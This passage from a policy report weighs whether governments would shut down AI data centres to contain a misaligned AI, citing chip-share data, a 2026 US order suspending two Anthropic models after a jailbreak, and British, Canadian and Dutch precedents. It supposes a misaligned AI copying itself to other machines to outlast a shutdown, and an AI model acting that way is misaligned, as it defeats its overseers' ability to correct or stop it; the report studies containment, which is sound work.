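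Disagreement about the danger has the same effect. RAND's model assumes that both countries assess the risks alike, though Abraham and colleagues recognise that real governments may not. If the full harm is 100 but a government doubts that the AI is misaligned, it should multiply the harm by the probability that the danger is real. A would join a closure by B and C if it put that probability above about 24%. The thresholds for B and C to join the other two are about 15% and 11%. If displaced work is worth 40 per unit, each host would need to think the danger at least 40% likely. A host below its threshold will stay open even if the others firmly promise to close, so they would need to show it evidence about the AI before a promise could help.

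## States that can act beyond their own borders

A state has less reason to wait if most of the world's AI chips are on its own territory, because work it shuts down would have few other places to restart. It has even less reason if it can also give orders to the companies that run sites abroad, or decide who may buy new chips. The United States has all three advantages to a far greater degree than any other state.

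### Three ways to rank AI computing power

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are (all acquired since 2022) | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owns them (end of 2025) | 71% for five companies alone | About 11%, measured by power use |
| Who designed them | Nvidia over 60%, Google and Amazon most of the rest | Huawei, a small share |

The location figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. The American share is rising. The United States accounted for 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

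Ownership is the closest worldwide measure of which country's companies operate the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* provides the Chinese figure, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* provides the supplier shares.

The 72% and 71% figures are close only by coincidence. The location figure includes American sites that belong to other companies, such as SpaceX, while the ownership figure includes chips that the five giants keep in Ireland, Malaysia and elsewhere. Neither figure shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Owners* that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that customers can rent chips located on another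 continent.

The supplier ranking differs again because Nvidia sells to nearly everyone. Google, unusually, runs about three quarters of its computing on chips it designed itself. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the leading chips, whoever designs them, so the US government needs Taiwan's cooperation to control the supply completely.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds similar mismatches throughout the industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam.

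### When one host has most of the chips

Suppose the United States closed all its AI facilities. A displacement rate of 70%, as in the three-host model, would send 50 units of work (70% of 72) to countries that now have 28. Their capacity would have to grow to almost three times its present size. If it could only double in the time available, the displacement rate could be no higher than:

28 ÷ 72 = 39%

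The world total would then fall to 56% of its old level. At the model's invented values, where full-scale harm is 100 and closing costs 40 per unit of computing, the closure would cost the United States 29 and reduce the harm to it by 44. The United States would therefore gain by acting alone, unlike any of the three hosts in the model. A host that large may also set off closures elsewhere. The gain disappears if the displacement rate passes 60%, which would require computing capacity in the rest of the world to grow to about two and a half times its present size.

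Growth like that would take years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, estimates that a new data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, before any delays from the war in Iran, and two to three years in most of the other countries it covers. In the first few days, the only spare capacity abroad would be idle chips. If foreign chips were 95% busy, they could take 1.4 units, or about 2% of what had closed.

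Even 1.4% is a lot of computing for a single model. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, so 1.4% is about 240,000. If a few copies of a misaligned AI could do all the damage, the size of the American share would not help.

If the United States closed its AI facilities, China would also become the largest host, with more than a third of the remaining computing before any work moved. A US government would count that as a first-mover cost. In the example, a loss of more than 15 would be enough to keep the United States from acting alone. The numbers are invented and don't measure the real loss, but Washington's concern about Chinese AI suggests that officials would consider it large.

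### American companies on foreign soil

The United States might also shut sites abroad by giving orders to the American companies that run them. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far this power could extend. In 2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They reviewed every entry themselves and listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

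The review counts a company as an operator if it runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it. Few projects disclose their computing power, so the review uses investment value as a substitute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
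| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but these include many of the most expensive. They accounted for all the investment with a known operator in 26 countries, while Chinese companies did so in eight. The 26 countries would be less dependable places to move work that the US government wanted to stop.

Richardson and colleagues add the American-run share abroad to an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. That gives Washington a possible legal claim over 76% of world capacity (54% plus 48% of the other 46%), or up to 80% for AI. Epoch AI's newer location figures imply slightly more. If American companies run 56% of AI computing outside the United States and China, and none in China, the total is:

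72% + (56% × 18%) = 82%

If the United States could close all of that, only 18 units would be left worldwide. Even if those 18 doubled, the world total would fall to 36%, compared with 56% if it closed only the sites on its own territory.

These numbers are rough. The search ended in 2024, before much of the current building boom, and its terms may have favoured government-backed projects over commercial ones. More than a third of the investment has no known operator. China publishes little about its data centres, so the review probably understates the Chinese share.

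A legal claim may also be hard to enforce. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data stored abroad, but shutting down a building in another country is a more drastic step. Richardson and colleagues expect the US government would have to negotiate with the host. A host that wanted to keep a site open could seize it or order the local staff to ignore instructions from headquarters.

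### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model worldwide through the company that owned it, without closing a data centre. Its order concerned access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos itself.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. It told the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no notice period and disabled both models that night.

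Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration the company had seen, the technique found a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government feared that hostile users could exploit such a technique, but it has not published its evidence.

It has not published the order or its legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.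 Just Security found no precedent for an order this broad, which covered every foreigner in the world.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic would have had to keep out every foreign user, including those living in the United States. An internet address can show roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies would need to consider internal controls for checking nationality. Anthropic said that switching the models off for everyone was the only way to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too.

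Public accounts of the harm caused by the order contain complaints but few figures. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic had extended access to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that over a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems. One cyber-law expert feared that AI companies would become less willing to let the government test their models. Kahn suggested in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the order could also put investors off Anthropic's planned share sale.

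Nobody appears to have published usage data showing whether customers moved to rival models. Customers could have switched to GPT-5.5, or stayed with Anthropic and used one of its other models, such as Opus 4.8. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 was a less likely destination because OpenAI had limited it to vetted partners at the government's request.

The government relaxed the order in late June by letting Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said Fable would return worldwide the next day. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).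 Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

This is the best evidence that a home state can act alone without the model it wants to stop simply moving elsewhere. Washington needed no treaty or help from host states, and the models were unavailable everywhere within hours. This cost far less than a closure, since the chips could keep running other models.

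But this case was easy because Anthropic obeyed the order, despite disagreeing with it, and had not published the models' weights. The order also restricted who could use the models, not whether they could run. As Anthropic described it, American employees could have kept using them inside the company. To contain a misaligned AI, a government would have to stop those internal copies too, and changing customer accounts would not affect an AI that had already copied itself to other machines.

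### Control over chips

Control over chips works more slowly. A state that stops exporting chips cannot switch off those already installed abroad, but it can limit how much displaced work a haven can take on later. American suppliers are hard to avoid. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed which chips it used. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that the chip shortage has given Washington more leverage because production cannot expand fast enough to meet demand.

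The US government has also begun to restrict the use of chips that are already installed. According to Daly and Cooper's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026), it issued rules on 16 November 2026 limiting remote access to advanced American chips and servers. The rules are meant to make it harder for China to train its best models on American chips. Similar rules could stop an operator from renting replacement capacity abroad after a closure, if the owners of those chips complied.

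Smugglers can evade such controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, describes a suggestive gap in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A haven under an American embargo could probably obtain some chips in the same way, though at a higher price and with delays.

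### Public weights and rival states

Washington could withdraw Fable because users reached it through services that Anthropic controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's permission. The home state can order the developer to take down the file, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, compares the Fable order to America's generally unsuccessful attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption software.

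Chip controls are also weak against small public models. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, a 2025 model with nearly 90 times as many parameters, on several benchmarks. OLMo's weights are public and take up 64 gigabytes (32 billion parameters at two bytes each), which fits in the memory of one high-end AI chip. The most dangerous models will probably be much bigger, but even a model a hundred times this size would need only a tiny fraction of the chips outside American control.

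China has its own chips, its own AI companies and a government that acts independently of the United States, but it has much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a figure that could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

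This means China could not take on most of the work that an American closure would displace, since 10 units cannot absorb 50. But a tenth of the world's AI computing power is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than enough to run a single misaligned AI on a large scale. If China had such an AI, or obtained a copy of the weights, American control over companies would do little to stop it, and chip controls would take effect too slowly. The United States would then need China's cooperation.

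### Resentment and independent capacity

Each use of these powers gives other states a reason to escape them. After the Fable order, some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI supply. If enough states secured their own supply, future American orders would affect fewer sites and models.

Europe has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that all its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its programme for very large AI sites in June 2025, but a year later construction had not begun on any of them. *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of world capacity, China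 15%, the United States 69%, which is only slightly less than now, and other countries 11%.

Building more sites at home would not by itself make a country independent, because an American company may run them on American chips. To keep a model running against Washington's wishes, a government needs its own operator, a supply of chips, and a model whose weights it already holds or whose owner will defy Washington. Publicly available models make the last requirement much easier to meet. Resentment may therefore weaken American control over models within a few years, while control over large amounts of computing lasts longer.

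### The threat to tax data centres abroad

At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them". He also said that his administration would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland to go ahead (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

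Trump gave no rate or start date for the proposed tax, and said he had not yet told his own officials about the idea. It is unclear whether he could impose it alone. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that the US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress for a law or rely on existing executive powers. Companies often need sites abroad for speed, backup and compliance with data-residency rules.

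A tax would have to be large to change where companies build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $540 million over its life, more than 5% of its value. In their model the United States is among the most attractive places to build, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. So if local opposition held up an American project for a year, its developer might prefer to build in Finland even if that meant paying a modest tax.

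If the tax worked, it would increase the share of computing on American territory and leave fewer sites abroad to take over work from a closed American facility. But it could also reduce Washington's influence over the remaining foreign sites. A country that still wanted a data centre would look for a non-American operator. Huawei makes too few chips for China to "take all of them" soon, so many of those operators would probably still buy from Nvidia. The United States would keep some control over their future chip supplies, but it could no longer order an American operator to shut the site down.

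## Whether fear of acting alone has held governments back

The fourth premise of the argument for waiting is that governments leave their AI facilities open because they expect that closing them would lose business for little gain in safety. This is hard to test. Closing a data centre produces a dated order, but a government that considers closing one and decides against it may leave only a confidential file. It may also have held back for reasons unrelated to other countries.

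### How to recognise deterrence

Fear of acting alone explains a government's inaction only if the government would have acted had others joined it. Other explanations make different predictions:

| Why a government holds back | Signs to look for | If other hosts promised to act too |
|---|---|---|
| It fears acting alone | Estimates of business lost to other countries, requests for joint action | It would act |
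| It doubts the danger | Official assessments that rate the danger as low | It would wait for better evidence |
| It lacks the legal power | Legal advice, draft laws | It would still need a new law |
| It depends on the industry | Concern about jobs, taxes and services that any closure would cost | It would probably still refuse |

Internal documents would be the best evidence, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. Until they are released, a government's actions are better evidence than its statements. A government held back only by fear of acting alone should follow quickly when its neighbours act, or pass a law that takes effect once enough of them have acted.

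Public statements are weaker evidence, because "nobody else will do it" is a convenient excuse. Suppose a government afraid to act alone would give that reason 90% of the time, and a government that doubted the danger would give it 60% of the time. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, hearing that reason raises the probability of fear of acting alone from 50% to only 60%.

### The British shutdown clause

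Britain came close to a direct test in 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the country's rules on protecting essential computer networks. Eleven other MPs signed the proposal: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, backed it. Its head, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't shut it down on its own soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

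New clause 12 would allow regulations empowering a minister to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. Operators would have to install equipment for carrying out a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

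The minister would have seven days to explain a shutdown to Parliament. If an operator disobeyed the regulations, officials could close its premises and give written reasons afterwards. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could order compensation, so taxpayers might pay part of the cost of the closure.

In the Commons debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel argued that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. But the Bill went to the House of Lords without the clause.

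In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron proposed a new version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and added prison terms of up to two years. It also covered any AI system operating from a data centre. The Commons text covered only systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which would probably exclude a model that a company was still testing internally. Neither version included anything about copies abroad or coordination with other host states.

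ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net". Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, also welcomed it, although a shutdown could affect data centres like those his industry relies on. He complained that Britain depends too much on foreign technology, not that data centres would leave. Civo has an interest in making that complaint because it sells a domestic alternative.

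The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reproduces part of the BBC report, also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about AI. He agreed that the switch would do little to protect Britain, because superintelligent systems built in the United States would still overwhelm it.

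Without government support, the clause was unlikely to become law. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on 24 November.

### What the refusal suggests

The Cabinet Office's objection resembles the displacement argument but doesn't depend on any work moving abroad. Suppose Britain has 2% of the world's AI computing. If it closed all of it and none reappeared abroad, 98% would still be running. With a displacement rate of 70%, the figure would be 99.4%. For a host this small, displacement makes very little difference to the danger, which remains because most of the copies were already abroad.

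That is a good objection if the AI can attack Britain from anywhere, but it is less convincing if the AI is doing harm through access that British users have given it. For example, an agent that helps run a power company's control systems might lose that access when a minister orders its shutdown, even though copies continue to run in other countries.

The objection also doesn't explain why the government rejected a standby power. Holding the power without using it doesn't drive work abroad, and a government that wanted to join a coordinated shutdown would need it. If fear of acting alone were the only obstacle, ministers should have wanted the power and promised to use it only with others.

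Ministers may have had several other reasons. They may have thought existing law was enough. The Bill already provides for national security directions to the organisations it regulates, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations. They may also have wanted to spare operators the cost of equipment and drills, or worried that the mere existence of the power would discourage investment.

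The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel had introduced a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, describing such a system as a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), published a few days before the Cabinet Office's statement, reports that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures. Sobel meant the bill as a first step towards international rules, and ControlAI was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so the bill's supporters were trying to solve the problem of acting alone by having one country go first.

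On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, expressed the fear of acting alone more directly. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Reynolds rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. Officials similarly worried that the government's AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

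Such a loss would be a first-mover cost, because an AI company can withhold a model from Britain much more easily than from every large market at once. Reynolds's statement therefore supports the fourth premise, with two reservations. It concerned regulation, not the closure of facilities, and the fear was that companies would stop supplying Britain, not that computing work would leave it. Britain's dependence on American models is also the reason it would lose by acting alone, so the first and last rows of the table are hard to separate in this case.

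The government acted less cautiously than this suggests. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the same Bill to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the plan, Smith (2026) says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refuse. If that reading is right, the government was willing to risk losing some access to foreign models to gain the power to investigate them, but not to gain the power to shut them down.

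### Canada's digital services tax

Retreats are easier to study than inaction because they leave a record. Canada's digital services tax took 3% of the revenue above C$20 million a year that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. It applied only to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, most of them American. Canada had waited for a shared international tax. In 2023 more than 130 countries and territories agreed to put off new taxes of this kind for another year, but Canada refused, and its Parliament passed the tax in June 2024. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025.

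On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax and threatened new tariffs within a week. On 29 June Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States nearly C$600 billion of goods a year, so a 1% fall would reduce its exporters' sales by nearly C$6 billion. Not all of that would be lost income, but the threat was clearly large compared with the revenue from the tax.

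Canada gained little by dropping the tax. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off the talks again over a television advertisement paid for by the province of Ontario. Canada still did not bring back the tax, and in November 2025 the government included a formal repeal in a budget bill.

Canada's tax was based on where the users were, so a company couldn't avoid it by putting its servers in another country. Canada gave way because another government threatened to punish it, not because companies might move.

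Canada was also not the first country to introduce such a tax. Britain has had a 2% tax since 2020 and kept it in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States, and France kept its 3% tax. Similar taxes elsewhere did not protect Canada, because the countries with digital taxes had no agreement to support one another and the United States could deal with each separately.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

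The Nexperia case is closer to an AI closure because the Dutch government acted against a foreign-owned company on its own territory. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year. The ministry said serious management failings threatened Europe's hold on important technology and production. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, within days. The Dutch did not act entirely alone, since American officials had already warned them that the company might need a new chief executive to avoid US export restrictions.

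China responded on 4 October by banning exports of Nexperia products made in China. About 70% of the chips Nexperia produced in Europe went to China for packaging, the last stage before sale, so the ban stopped much of the company's supply to carmakers. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. It expected the shortage to reduce its yearly operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion.

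China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. On 19 November, fifty days after the intervention began, Karremans suspended the order and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

The suspension didn't settle the dispute. Nexperia's Chinese unit had told its staff they could ignore instructions from headquarters, and headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company and left Zhang suspended. The minister's order would have expired by October 2026 anyway.

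Most of the immediate damage came from retaliation, and much of the cost fell on carmakers in other countries. Factories didn't leave the Netherlands, but some relocation followed as the Chinese unit looked for wafer suppliers in China. The Dutch government had intervened to keep technology in Europe, so this was an unwelcome result.

Companies can relocate AI workloads only if they find chips elsewhere, which may take months. Another government can retaliate within days, as Canada and the Netherlands found, and it can choose a target worth far more than the original dispute. A low displacement rate is therefore little reassurance to a host that plans to close sites owned by companies from a powerful state. Most of those companies are based in the United States, which showed with its Fable 5 order that it can make a model unavailable abroad within hours.

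Even if all the host states closed their facilities together, a home state that opposed the closure could retaliate. The hosts would have to include that state in the agreement or share the losses of any member it punished.

### The dispute over regulatory flight

AI companies have often warned that strict rules will send their work elsewhere. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

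In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's requirements included that developers of the largest models be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, but his main objection in the veto message was that it singled out large models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The public record doesn't establish whether OpenAI's warning influenced him.

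Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, answers the broader case against regulation in the essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri's target is the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules so that it can stay ahead in AI, which the essay calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri makes three main objections:

- Leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting safety for a brief advantage.
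- Rules needn't slow innovation. Clear rules reduce uncertainty, investment flows to regulated markets, and environmental standards helped to create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
- Deregulation makes countries less secure, because it makes propaganda tools, help with biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more widely available.

Abiri thinks the belief persists because it suits technology companies and gives politicians a simple story. If each country drops its rules to gain an advantage over the others, all become more exposed.

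The second objection is the most relevant to flight, and the evidence about where companies build gives it some support. Strict data laws did not reduce the number of data centres in the countries that Kässi and Lehdonvirta studied, and investors remained interested in Dublin despite the long halt to grid connections there. But a company can keep operating under a safety rule by complying with it, which is not possible under a closure order. Abiri's argument is therefore a better answer to warnings about regulation than to warnings about closures.

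If AI capabilities spread as quickly as described in the first objection, a country loses less by slowing down, but a dangerous system that one host has shut down is also more likely to appear in another country before long.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI on the milder threat, that companies will withhold their products. The Centre found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. So most models arrived without such a delay even under the EU's stricter rules. The difference of four percentage points roughly indicates the effect of those rules, though companies may have had other reasons for releasing models later in the EU. Smith worries that the few missing models may be the best ones for finding security flaws, in which case the loss would be serious despite the low percentages.

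### Governments that acted alone anyway

Fear of acting alone has not stopped every government. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, which no other Western government had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, on 28 April, after making several of the changes Italy wanted. It had added privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training.

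Italy's order against ChatGPT seems to have done users little harm, and only briefly. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found a rise in the use of tools for getting around online blocks. Some Italians had probably gone back to using ChatGPT through foreign connections, so the harm was small partly because people could evade the order. Similar evasion would be a problem for a government trying to cut off a dangerous AI.

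China banned Bitcoin mining without waiting for other countries, and New York paused permits for large data centres while most other American states hesitated. These cases show that governments sometimes accept the risk of losing business. But they are weaker evidence of how governments would act against a misaligned AI, because the benefits these governments wanted were mostly local. New York's grid is under less strain if a data centre goes to another state, and Chinese officials could stop mining at home whether or not it continued in Kazakhstan. A misaligned AI that moved abroad could still do harm in the country it left.

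The Fable 5 order is a better comparison because it targeted foreign users everywhere, but most host states can't give orders to the company that owns a model.

These examples also can't show how often fear has stopped governments from acting, because they include Italy, China and New York, which acted, but not any government that quietly dropped a similar plan. Canada and the Netherlands both acted and changed course when the consequences became clear, so they are not examples of governments that were afraid to start. Their recent experience may still deter others, since it shows ministers considering a closure how quickly a larger power can respond.

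No government is known to have wanted to close AI facilities and held back only because it expected the work to move abroad. Britain is the closest case, and its government may soon provide better evidence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. If they join and British ministers still refuse a power to shut down data centres, fear of acting alone was probably not the ministers' main reason for refusing. If the ministers adopt the power once other countries have joined, the fourth premise will have much stronger support.

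## What other fields show about acting together

The fifth premise of the argument for waiting is that an agreement among host states would remove the reason to wait. Governments have never closed AI facilities together, so the evidence has to come from other fields where an activity could move across a border. In those fields, governments and companies have tried to cover every haven at once, to act in several countries on the same day, and to keep a treaty from taking effect until enough states had joined, with penalties for states that stayed out and money for those that couldn't afford to join. Economists have also run laboratory experiments on whether people cooperate better when they know exactly where a danger begins.

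### Covering every haven: bank secrecy

For decades, rich people could hide money from their own tax authority by keeping it in a country with strict bank secrecy. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

Each treaty covered one pair of countries and provided information only on request. France could ask Switzerland about a named person it already had good reason to suspect, but it couldn't ask for a list of all French clients. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

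In *The End of Bank Secrecy*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) used confidential figures on the deposits that each country's residents held in 13 havens. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that didn't. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Companies own many of these deposits and had no reason to react, so the fall among tax evaders was probably nearer 22%.

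But total deposits in the havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the international standard, and its deposits grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011. Guernsey signed 19, and its deposits fell by 15%. After France and Switzerland agreed to share information, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was secretly recorded suggesting that $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts be moved to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had a treaty with France.

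These results allow an estimate of the displacement rate. Suppose French residents keep 100 units in havens, 10 of them in Switzerland. In one of Johannesen and Zucman's calculations, a French-Swiss treaty reduces the Swiss deposits by about 14%, or 1.4 units, and raises French deposits in the other havens by an average of 1.2%, or 1.1 units. The displacement rate is then 1.1 ÷ 1.4, or about 80%. The estimate is imprecise, and the steady worldwide total suggests the true rate could be even higher.

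The G20's rule encouraged this result because it counted treaties rather than money. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and those treaties did nothing for countries losing tax. Covering every pair would have taken about 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favoured a "big bang", a single agreement that covers all havens at once.

Governments soon tried something close to that. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out the Common Reporting Standard. Each year, banks in participating countries report the accounts of foreign residents to their own tax authority, which automatically passes the information to the countries where the owners live. The first exchanges took place in 2017. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review for the EU Tax Observatory (Parrinello, 2026), the standard had 125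 participants by 2025. They include all the big offshore centres but not the United States, which has its own system.

Several studies have measured how deposits in havens responded, including an OECD working paper, *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, and an International Monetary Fund paper, *Hidden Treasure* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019). *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) used data that separated households from companies.

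| Study | Fall under treaties on request | Fall under automatic exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Zucman | 11% | Not studied |
| OECD working paper | About 10% | 22% |
| Beer and colleagues | No significant effect | 25% |
| Bénétrix and colleagues | Not studied | 12.5% overall, 28.5% for households |

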